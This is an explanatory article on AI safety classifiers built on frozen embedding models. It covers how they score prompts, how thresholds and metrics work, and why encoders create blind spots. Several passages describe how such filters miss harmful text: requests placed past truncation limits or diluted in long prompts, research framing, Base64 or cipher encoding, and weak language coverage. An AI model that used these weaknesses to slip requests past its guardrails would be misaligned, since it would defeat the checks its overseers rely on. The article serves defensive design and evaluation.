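# Safety classifiers and the blind spots they inherit from embedding models

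## How a safety classifier on a frozen embedding model works

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and blocks that text or lets it pass. It is also called a guardrail or a moderation filter. Developers use it against hate speech, requests for help with weapons or hacking, and attacks on the language model itself. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions that override the application developer's own, often from a web page or file that the model reads.

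Many of these classifiers consist of a large *encoder* and a small *head*. The encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the text. The head turns the embedding into a risk score. The developer of the classifier trains only the head and leaves the encoder *frozen*, exactly as its maker, often another company, released it. Some encoders are purpose-built embedding models, used mainly for search, that place texts of similar meaning near one another, or questions near their answers. Others are language models, and the developer uses the intermediate numbers they compute when predicting the next word. Findings about one kind of encoder may not apply to the other.

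Developers usually build the encoder for some purpose other than catching harmful text. The classifier works to the extent that the encoder still gives harmful and harmless texts different embeddings.

### From prompt to verdict

When a prompt arrives, the encoder's tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder can only accept a limited number of tokens at a time, so the developer has to cut or split longer prompts. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) tested four embedding models. Two accept at most 512 tokens, roughly a page of English, and one accepts up to 8,192.

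The encoder then computes a vector for each token and revises it layer by layer. These intermediate vectors are its *hidden states*. Because prompts vary in length and the head needs an input of constant size, a *pooling* step reduces the token vectors to one. Mean pooling averages them. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one, which suits most language models because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. PIShield, a prompt-injection detector described in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), uses the last token's vector from layer 13 of 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For a given embedding model, the pooled vector has the same length for every text. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) uses three embedding models, whose vectors contain 384, 1,024 or 1,536 numbers.

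The pooling method can determine what a classifier catches. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained heads on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained mostly on short prompts, then tested the heads on attacks placed inside very long prompts full of ordinary code. A linear head with mean pooling missed 99.13% of these attacks, because averaging over the whole prompt diluted the signal from the few tokens that revealed the attack. A head that used the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3.03%.

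Two rescaling steps often follow, though some systems skip one or both. *Normalisation* divides the vector by its own length, so that only its direction counts. *Standardisation* takes each number, or feature, subtracts its average over the training texts and divides by its standard deviation, so that no feature dominates merely because its values run large. Write z(x) for the embedding of text x after these steps. A linear head holds one weight per feature, the vector w, and a constant b, and computes the score

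s(x) = w · z(x) + b.

The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Many systems then use the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to map the score s to a value between 0 and 1. If the result reaches the *threshold*, the system blocks the prompt or sends it to a slower, more careful check. Otherwise, it lets the prompt through.

A toy encoder with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let a prompt of three tokens have the vectors (2, 1), (4, 5) and (3, 6). Mean pooling gives (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that over the training texts both features average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Standardisation then gives z = (−1, 1). With weights w = (−0.5, 1.5) and b = −1, the score is

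s = (−0.5)(−1) + (1.5)(1) − 1 = 1,

and σ(1) is about 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the prompt and a threshold of 0.9 lets it pass. Now let someone switch the encoder to last-token pooling and forget to retrain the head. The same prompt enters as (3, 6), the score rises to 3.18, the logistic function gives 0.96, and both thresholds block it. The prompt and the head are the same as before.

### Thresholds and measures

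The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a developer accepts more false positives to catch more harmful texts. The *operating point* is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

To set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, a developer scores a large set of harmless texts that played no part in training and picks the score that only the top 1% reach. With 10,000 texts, this is the hundredth-highest score, and chance leaves the true rate somewhere around 0.8 to 1.2%. A much smaller set is less reliable because, with 200 texts, the threshold depends on the second-highest score alone. Recall is then the share of harmful texts that reach the threshold, and the developer can't set it separately. *Multi-Tier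 Edge Triage* (2026), a study of guardrails for medical chatbots, reports that a head on the frozen embedding model BGE-Large caught 78.67% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-positive rate.

Developers balance false alarms against missed attacks in different ways. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That is close to a false-positive rate as long as hardly any of those conversations are harmful. Kramár's team instead minimised a weighted sum of errors. Because real attacks are very rare, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. The same trade-off applies to safety classifiers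 of any design. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers, accepting more blocks on benign requests in exchange for more assurance against harmful ones.

Many papers report a single figure, F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

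A classifier's precision and F1 score depend heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless texts. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 800 harmful texts and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.88. On a day's traffic of a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, the same classifier flags 800 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 0.07 and its F1 to 0.14.

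*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six pairs, and AUROC is 0.83. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change AUROC but could push more texts over a fixed threshold, so a classifier with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold it uses.

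Figures from different papers should also be compared with care. Ayub and Majumdar report an F1 of 0.80 but an AUROC of only 0.637 for one logistic-regression head. That F1 cannot be for malicious prompts alone, because they made up 23.54% of the data, and at that share the precision and recall behind it would imply an AUROC of at least 0.75. The F1 is presumably an average over malicious and harmless prompts, which the larger harmless class raises.

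### Trained heads, stored examples and probes

The most common form is a trained head on a purpose-built embedding model. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both use the formula above but find w and b differently. Random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, can draw nonlinear boundaries, as can small neural networks.

It is still unclear whether a straight boundary is enough. Ayub and Majumdar plotted malicious and harmless prompts in two dimensions and saw no clean split, but the plots are weak evidence, since one of them kept only about 24% of the variation in OpenAI's embeddings. Their comparison of heads is stronger evidence. A random forest on OpenAI's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.764, well above the linear head. However, in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained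 linear heads on both embedding models and language models and often got F1 scores above 0.90 for finance, regulation and law. Their scores fell to the mid-0.70s for social media and were no better for implicit hate speech. A single direction seems to work better when harmful requests share a recognisable subject than when the harm lies in tone or intent.

A classifier can also work without a trained head by comparing each new embedding with stored ones. Galinkin and Sablotny filled a vector database, a store that finds nearby vectors quickly, with known jailbreaks and harmless prompts. For each new prompt, they looked up the one or ten nearest entries by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and averaged the results, counting jailbreaks as positive and harmless prompts as negative. A developer can extend such a classifier without training by adding one example.

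A simpler version keeps only an average. For a Japanese chatbot on export-control law, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, took the embeddings e₁ … e_N of 86 on-topic questions and computed their centroid,

C = (e₁ + … + e_N) / N.

The filter refuses any prompt whose cosine similarity to C falls below a threshold, to keep off-topic and dangerous questions from reaching the expensive model behind it. This is a case of the linear formula. For an embedding of unit length, cosine similarity to C is the dot product with C divided by the length of C, so the centroid takes the place of w. Unlike a trained w, the centroid depends only on the permitted questions and not on the unwanted ones. Rzepka's group compared the filter with a linear support vector machine trained on the same 86 permitted questions and 86 unwanted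 ones.

An *activation probe* is a classifier head that takes a language model's hidden states as input, often those of the model it guards. Kramár's team used one layer from the middle of Gemini and read only the user's prompt. The Anthropic probe concatenates the hidden states of all layers, and using fewer layers let more attacks through. It gives a new score after each token, so it can stop an answer partway through. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd token does not end a conversation.

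Some developers use a separate language model purely as an encoder. PIShield does this with Llama. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) uses a guard model, which is a language model already tuned for safety, and runs it only as far as the layer it needs. Ermellino's group chose that layer by fitting a linear direction at each layer and picking the one whose direction had the highest AUROC on 100 validation prompts.

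### Why developers leave the encoder frozen

The main alternative is to fine-tune a language model's own weights to make a guard model, as Meta did with Llama Guard. Training on labelled examples changes how the model represents texts, so it can learn distinctions that the original model captured poorly or not at all. The developer also has a complete copy of the model and decides when it changes, but someone has to train and run a large model.

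*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation classifier for Singapore's mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, built by a team mainly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In a pilot test on Singlish, the local form of English, the team trained a head on frozen OpenAI embeddings in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor. Training Llama Guard 3 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, took 16 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The head scored an F1 of 82.9 on the team's own test set, against 82.1 for Llama Guard. On a public Singlish benchmark, Llama Guard won by 89.8 to 85.8. A team that expects to retrain often, as slang and policy change, may reasonably accept a score four points lower on one benchmark so that it can train in a minute.

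Small heads also need little data. PIShield's has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each of the 4,096 features and one constant. Fitting this kind of logistic regression is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. *ESLD* trains on 1,500 attacks and 1,500 harmless prompts, and Ermellino's group used 500 examples per English-language domain. LionGuard 2's final head is larger, with 850,000 parameters, and was trained on 26,207 texts. Tan's team reports that fine-tuned guard models often need more than a million training examples.

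Classifiers built on frozen embedding models are also fast. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, two frozen encoders running locally took 15.9 and 25.9 milliseconds per prompt, while a cloud language model acting as judge took 1,612, or 62 to 101 times as long. The encoder accounts for nearly all of a frozen classifier's time. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports 35.27 milliseconds for the embedding step and 2.32 for its fastest head. A developer can therefore run several heads on one embedding with little added time, as LionGuard 2 does for six categories of harm and an overall safe-or-unsafe output.

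A probe on the guarded model doesn't need a separate encoder, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. Cunningham's team estimated that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computing overhead of roughly 1% for a whole system with a probe as its first stage, down from 23.7% for the company's earlier classifiers, which were separate language models.

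### Systems in use

Researchers and companies have described the following classifiers in some detail.

| System | Encoder | Head | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's jailbreak detector | Purpose-built embedding models, including one from Snowflake | Random forest | Finding jailbreaks in prompts | Galinkin and Sablotny |
| LionGuard 2 | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | Small neural network with seven outputs | Moderating text for Singapore government services | Tan and colleagues |
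| Anthropic's probe | Hidden states of Claude | Linear | First screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Google's probe | Hidden states of Gemini | Weighted averages over ten-token windows | Finding cyberattack requests in prompts | Kramár and colleagues |

Neither company relies on a probe alone. Anthropic's probe passes suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. Because a flag from the probe triggers a second check rather than a refusal, the probe's threshold can be set low. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with further probes to detect cybersecurity misuse, as Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced.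 Google's researchers also recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. They report that their findings shaped the probes now running in Gemini, though the deployed versions may differ from the one in the table.

### Where the encoder enters

The encoder determines which differences between texts reach the head. If it maps a harmful request and a harmless one to the same vector, w · z(x) + b gives them the same score, whatever the weights. The encoder also determines how texts lie relative to one another. A linear head works when harmful texts lie towards one side. When they are scattered in patches among harmless ones, the developer needs trees, a neural network or stored examples, and enough data to locate the patches.

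Everything the developer adds, including the weights, training averages, stored examples and threshold, is specific to one encoder's coordinates. Tan's team therefore warns that any update to OpenAI's embedding model may require retraining and retesting LionGuard 2. If a new version returns vectors of the usual length, the software reports no error and the head still produces a score.

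## Why no classifier can recover what the embedding leaves out

Suppose an encoder gives 100 different prompts the same embedding, and 30 of them are harmful. The classifier then gives all 100 the same score and verdict, so it either passes 30 harmful prompts or blocks 70 harmless ones. Training the classifier on more data, making it bigger or changing its threshold can't reduce the errors below 30.

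### The error bound

The general form of this limit compares three error rates. Let X be a random text from the traffic and f(X) its embedding. R*(X) is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with access to the whole text, which statisticians call the Bayes error. It is above zero only if the text itself does not settle the label, for example because the same chemistry question can come from a student or a poisoner. R*(f(X)) is the lowest error rate that any head could reach with the embedding alone, and R(g∘f) is the error rate of g, the head that the developer actually trained. Then

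R*(X) ≤ R*(f(X)) ≤ R(g∘f).

An encoder with a head on top is itself a text classifier, so the best classifier of that form cannot beat the best text classifier of any form. This gives the left inequality. The right inequality holds because R*(f(X)) is the minimum over all heads, and g is one of them.

The argument still holds if missed attacks are weighted more heavily than false alarms, as they should be when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the encoder makes every harmful prompt look harmless, the classifier catches no attacks, but its unweighted error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

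An encoder can discard much of a text's information without making classification less accurate. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) shows that the best possible classifier loses no accuracy exactly when no text that is more likely harmful shares an embedding with one that is more likely harmless. Whether an encoder meets this condition depends on the texts. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, illustrate this with a map that records only whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. The map loses nothing needed for classification when one class fills the inside and the other the outside, but it fails once both classes have points inside. Similarly, an encoder can separate every familiar attack from harmless text and still give a new attack the same embedding as a harmless text.

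Embeddings can still be a good choice, because the bound applies to the best possible classifier, which nobody has enough labelled examples to find. Rimanic's group tested nearest-neighbour classifiers on 30 feature transformations and found that, with limited data, the easier geometry helped far more than the lost information hurt.

Different prompts sometimes get identical embeddings, most simply when the encoder cuts off its input. For their retrieval experiments in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) cut texts at 350 tokens for one embedding model and 512 for another. Prompts that differ only after the cut have the same embedding, so a harmful request placed there does not affect the classifier's score.

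### Near-collisions

Encoders more often give two texts embeddings that are close but not equal. For a linear head, the constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what remains:

|s(x) − s(x′)| = |w · (f(x) − f(x′))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so a cosine of 0.98 means a distance of √0.04 = 0.2. If ‖w‖ = 10, their scores differ by at most 2, and a difference of 2 can move the logistic output from 0.27 to 0.73, across a threshold of 0.5.

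The head reaches this maximum only if w points exactly along the difference between the two embeddings. If w is unrelated to that difference, the typical gap in 1,024 dimensions is √1,024 = 32 times smaller, or about 0.06. A linear head therefore needs training examples that turn w towards that difference.

Larger weights would also widen the gap. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for a linear head on a Qwen language model's hidden states, not on a purpose-built embedding model. These imply a ‖w‖ of about 35, which would raise the limit in the example from 2 to 7. But large weights also magnify every other small difference, including meaningless ones. Standardisation has a similar effect, because dividing by small standard deviations stretches distances. In systems that standardise, the distance in the formula is therefore measured after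 that step.

This bound does not apply to decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which can draw a boundary between two vectors however close they are. They still need examples on both sides to learn where to draw it.

### What embedding training rewards

Developers of purpose-built embedding models usually train them on pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. A common training loss, InfoNCE, is for a query q with matching document d⁺

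L = −log [ exp(sim(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, d)/τ) ],

where sim is usually cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the matching document and a set of others. The loss falls as the match becomes more similar to the query than the others are. It contains no term for harm. Unless the training data set a harmful request against a harmless one on the same subject, the loss gives the encoder little reason to separate them.

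Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that a standard scale for rating sentence similarity mainly measures topic. Two sentences score zero only if their topics differ, so a statement and its denial can rate as fairly similar. Cao tested embedding models by comparing sentences with their paraphrases and with versions that had a "not" added or removed. Across the models, a close paraphrase was nearer to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases. When human raters had judged the paraphrase only roughly equivalent to the original, the negation was nearer about half the time.

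The problem is worse for long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses the SONAR sentence encoder to compare a long sentence about grant funding with two near-copies. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence changed the embedding less, giving a similarity of 0.98, as in the worked example above.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same problem in a deployed filter meant to detect when rewriting changes an instruction's meaning. The filter caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. One changed an order to withhold a study drug into an order to administer it, but the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Frias then tested whether encoders could distinguish reversals from paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best encoders did so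 with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the deployed encoder was near chance. The tests were small, with ten pairs per condition and labels from one annotator, but they suggest that the loss varies a good deal between encoders.

Cosine results like these apply directly to classifiers that compare a prompt with stored examples. They are weaker evidence that a trained head has the same blind spots, because it can give a large weight to a feature that hardly affects the cosine.

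**Word order.** An encoder that averages fixed word vectors produces exact collisions. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) uses the captions "a blue dog and a red car" and "a blue car and a red dog", which have the same average because they contain the same words. Such encoders are still being developed because they need little compute. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes one and lists its insensitivity to word order as a limitation. Transformer encoders take position into account, so reordering the words produces at worst a near-collision.

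A harmful request and a safety lecture can share a topic, and the same harmful goal can appear as a film script, a research question or a plain demand. *Reflex-Guard* argues that its BGE embeddings capture a prompt's main intent, but concedes that framing a harmful prompt as research or education moves it towards the region between the two classes. Training on intent seems to help. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), guardrails caught more harmful requests with reference examples chosen by a small retriever trained to match intent than with examples chosen by much larger general embedding models.

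Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, studied language models' hidden states rather than purpose-built embeddings. They built pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framings, and pairs with the same framing but different goals. They used these pairs to train a small module that splits a frozen hidden state into one vector for the goal and another for the framing. A jailbreak detector that used the framing vector improved on existing methods across several model families. In those models, at least, the hidden states contained information about both goal and framing, but mixed together.

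Embedding models probably place encoded harmful text near other strings that look similar, whatever the text means, though the evidence is indirect. A message in Base64 or a simple cipher reaches the encoder with its information intact, but training on ordinary sentence pairs does not reward decoding it. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that much less unusual input can also affect embedding models. Some react to extra whitespace, and an encoder with 8 billion parameters did badly on single words that one with 110 million handled well.

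Mean pooling dilutes a short passage in a long text, since five tokens out of 500 contribute only 1% of the average. This happened with the simplest of Google's probes. Larger encoders do not reliably fix the problem. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested how well Chinese encoders find fine details in passages. Even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made mistakes, and within one family a model with 0.1 billion parameters beat one with 1.5 billion.

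### How much one vector can hold

Some of these losses might come from squeezing a text into a vector of fixed length, whatever the training. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this kind for search. Take n documents and demand that for every possible set of k documents some query vector scores those k above all the rest, by a gap of at least 2γ. With unit vectors of dimension d, this requires

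d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Each set needs its own query vector, any two of these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points fit on a sphere at that spacing. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

Weller's team also built a test called LIMIT from simple statements about who likes what. Each query has two correct answers among 50,000 documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100. Too few dimensions can't be the only cause, because in a version with only 46 documents, 12 dimensions were enough when the researchers optimised the vectors directly, yet real models with far more dimensions failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents as text, answered every query correctly.

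Later work mostly attributes the failures to training rather than geometry. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the dimension needed for nearly the best possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. Wikum and colleagues used existing models' document embeddings to calculate a vector for each query that would retrieve the right documents. These vectors gave at least 95% recall on nearly every dataset, while the models' query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. However, *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs theoretical patterns of relevance for which the dimension of a single vector must grow exponentially.

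These results apply only partly to safety classifiers. The weights w correspond to a query and the harmful texts to the documents it should retrieve, but a moderation team needs to pick out only a few sets of texts, not every possible set. For one fixed policy, a single dimension would be enough if the encoder's maker had trained it to output harmfulness. However, the maker fixes the embedding before the developer writes the policy. A linear head on d features can usually produce any labelling of d + 1 texts, but for any d + 2 texts there is some labelling it can't produce. Whether a real policy requires such a labelling is an empirical question.

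Keeping one vector per token avoids much of the information loss that comes from compressing a text into a single vector. In Wikum's experiments, a multi-vector encoder trained on LIMIT found 99.8% of the correct answers to new queries, compared with 6.8% for a much larger single-vector model. A developer with access to the token vectors can do something similar by feeding them to the classifier head before any pooling, as in the window-based Google probe.

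### Three causes of a miss

The encoder is only one possible reason a classifier keeps missing some kind of harmful text. If the embedding lacks the information, the remedy is another encoder. If the information is there but the classifier's head can't use it, for example because harmful texts are scattered in patches that no straight boundary can separate from harmless ones, the remedy is another type of head. If the head could use the information but never had examples to learn from, the remedy is more training data.

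A retraining experiment can distinguish between the causes. The developer collects labelled examples of the missed kind, along with harmless texts of similar wording, topic and format. Without the harmless texts, a head could score well by flagging everything in the new format. The developer sets some of the examples aside, trains the same type of head on the rest plus the original data, and measures recall on the held-out examples at the old false-positive rate. If recall stays low, the developer tries a more flexible head, such as a random forest or a small neural network. If that fails too, the developer fine-tunes a language model, which reads the text itself, on the same examples as a control.

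| Same head, retrained | More flexible head | Model reading the text | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches them | Not needed | Not needed | The head had no such training examples |
| Misses them | Catches them | Not needed | The first head could not use the information |
| Misses them | Misses them | Catches them | The embedding lacks the information, or holds it too faintly for the data available |
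| Misses them | Misses them | Misses them | Unclear labels, too few examples, or harm that depends on facts outside the text |

The held-out examples are essential because success on the training set is no evidence that the embedding holds anything useful. A linear head on 1,024 features can usually fit 200 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. When Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned two embedding models with LoRA, average recall on one benchmark was 0.96 to 0.98 for the training queries and 0.15 to 0.25 for new ones.

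A classifier's held-out score also depends on who wrote the test examples. Frias fitted a repaired version of the drift filter, with word overlap as a second input, on one set of texts and tested it on two others. It scored 0.750 on the first test set. On the second, which was written in a separate session, it scored 0.533, barely better than guessing. Examples from one template or one author can share quirks that a classifier head learns instead of the harm.

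Cao's work on negation includes a case where embeddings contained information that plain cosine similarity did not use. On a harder test, the model had to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates containing negations and antonyms. Plain cosine similarity on eight frozen embedding models averaged 59% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Cao then gave more weight to the features that best separated paraphrases from negations in 200 training examples. This raised accuracy to 74% without changing the encoders. With 500 or 1,000 examples, accuracy levelled off at 75%. The remaining errors could occur because the embeddings lack the necessary information or because using it requires more than one weight per feature. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing a more flexible head.

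When every head a developer tries fails, that is always weaker evidence than a success. The failures rule out only those heads trained on that amount of data, while the bound applies to all possible heads.

### Why a second head adds little

Developers often stack filters in the hope that one catches what the other misses. Suppose that two filters each miss a share m of harmful texts and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

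m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each filter misses 10% of harmful texts (m = 0.1), two independent filters would together miss 1%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, they would together miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, so the second filter would catch about a third of the harmful texts the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths.

A shared encoder can easily produce a correlation of that size. Suppose the encoder makes 6% of harmful texts indistinguishable from harmless ones, so both heads miss them, and each head misses another 4%, for a total of 10%. Even if those other misses are independent, the heads jointly miss about 6.2% of harmful texts, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.57. False alarms can also double, because if either head can block a text and each flags 1% of harmless texts, the pair may block up to 2%.

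The 0.6 is only an illustration. A developer can measure the actual ρ by running both filters on the same labelled harmful texts. If each filter misses 100 of 1,000 texts and they have 64 misses in common, ρ is 0.6.

In a small test, Frias found that changing the decision rule did not help when the input stayed the same. Replacing the fixed threshold with a ranking of the most similar pairs still produced wrong matches, and a method with an adaptive threshold detected none of 20 reversals of meaning with any of the encoders. These rules all used the same cosine score, so their results are more closely linked than those of two classifier heads that weight the features differently.

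Changing the prompt around the text may not add much information either. *ReverseEOL* (2026) took embeddings from language models' hidden states and compared three prompts meant to capture a text's meaning. The resulting embeddings arranged the texts in almost the same way (similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical), and combining two of them improved results little on general embedding benchmarks. Adding an embedding of the text in reverse order helped consistently, because it carried information that the others did not.

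A filter with a different encoder, or a language model that reads the text itself, can reduce joint misses much further if it does not lose the same information. Rimanic and colleagues give a minimal example with two maps. One keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, while the other turns positive numbers into zero and keeps the size of negative ones. Each map can completely erase the distinction between two classes, but the two outputs together determine the original number.

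## What changes when only the embedding model is swapped

The error bound shows that an encoder can limit a classifier, but not how much real encoders do. To measure this, researchers embed the same labelled texts with several encoders, train the same type of head on each set of embeddings, and compare the results on the same test texts.

Comparisons that swap only the embedding model are rarely perfectly controlled. The classifier head can change too, because a neural-network head needs three times as many first-layer weights for an encoder that returns 3,072 numbers as for one that returns 1,024. Many studies also report only F1 at a fixed threshold, so a low score may just mean that the threshold suits that encoder badly.

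### Six encoders for LionGuard 2

Tan and colleagues trained the head of LionGuard 2, the Singapore government's moderation classifier, once on each of six multilingual embedding models. They tested each version on 13,307 of their own held-out texts, about half forum comments and half synthetic, and on RabakBench, a public benchmark of Singlish texts with Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions. The table gives F1, in percent, for the safe-or-unsafe output.

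| Encoder | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Internal test | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 77.0 | 3,072 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 72.9 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 61.4 | – | – | – | 87.2 | 1,024 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 38.9 | 3.8 | 69.0 | 1,536 |
| BGE-M3 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 | 63.2 | 1,024 |
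| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 44.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 1,024 |

Three Qwen3 cells are blank because the published paper repeats Cohere v3's figures there exactly, almost certainly by mistake. The Chinese and Malay columns may also be swapped, since elsewhere the same paper gives LionGuard 2's score as 87.8 for Malay and 78.4 for Chinese.

On the public Singlish benchmark, the best and worst encoders are 43.5 points apart, and OpenAI's leads the runner-up by 24. On the internal test set, Qwen3-Embedding beats OpenAI's encoder by 87.2 to 77.0. If the 87.2 is right, a team that tested only on its own data would have chosen Qwen3 and scored 27 points lower on Singlish than with OpenAI's encoder. But the 87.2 may be wrong, because it comes from the row with the copied figures and the paper's text describes OpenAI's encoder as the best overall.

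The comparison may also slightly favour OpenAI, because the team used text-embedding-3-large to remove near-duplicates from the training data, but that could hardly explain a 24-point lead.

Tan and colleagues measured each encoder's alignment, the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their translations, but it did not predict which encoder would perform best. Snowflake's encoder had the best alignment, with 0.849 for Malay, 0.739 for Tamil and 0.759 for Chinese, but it gave the worst results on Singlish. OpenAI's encoder was less well aligned for Malay and Tamil than Cohere v3 and BGE-M3, but it outperformed both. Alignment was of some use in anticipating the worst failure, that of Cohere v4, which scored only 0.351 between English and Tamil, about half of v3's 0.696.

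Such a measure can mislead. An encoder that gives almost any two texts a high cosine similarity will also score well on translations. Even when languages are perfectly aligned, harmful and harmless texts may not be separated within each language.

Tan's team suspects that OpenAI's encoder did best because its longer vectors capture finer distinctions. The other results in the table offer little support for this, since Cohere v4 has longer vectors than v3 but did worse on every test.

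### Languages the encoder covers poorly

LionGuard 2's training texts are in English and Singlish, with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words appearing only where Singlish speakers mix them in. Its scores in those three languages therefore depend almost entirely on the encoder, which has to embed a harmful Malay sentence, for example, close to the harmful Singlish sentences the classifier head was trained on. With OpenAI's encoder, the classifier worked well on Chinese and Malay but less well on Tamil.

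With Cohere v4, the classifier's F1 in Tamil was 3.8, which means it caught only about 2% of the harmful texts. Cohere's older v3 had scored 56.4, so a developer can't assume that a vendor's newer encoder covers a language at least as well as the old one. F1 alone doesn't show whether v4's embeddings lack the information needed to identify harmful Tamil texts or whether the classifier merely scored those texts below its threshold.

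The team tried to close the gap with more data. A head trained on Singlish alone scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts. Adding Malay and Tamil translations of the Singlish training texts lowered the score to 23.1, and training on the Tamil translations alone gave 21.2. The team suspects that GPT-4o mini, which produced the translations, lost much of the toxicity or missed the context. If so, many training texts carried the wrong label, and it would take genuine Tamil examples to test whether the embeddings hold enough information about harm in Tamil. A Tamil-centred model, sarvam-m, also did poorly.

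The harm in these texts is recognisable. On the same Tamil benchmark, Llama Guard 4, which reads the text itself, scored 73.0 and Google's Model Armor scored 73.4, compared with 66.6 for LionGuard 2. Both were trained on different data from LionGuard 2, so the encoder may not be the only cause of the difference.

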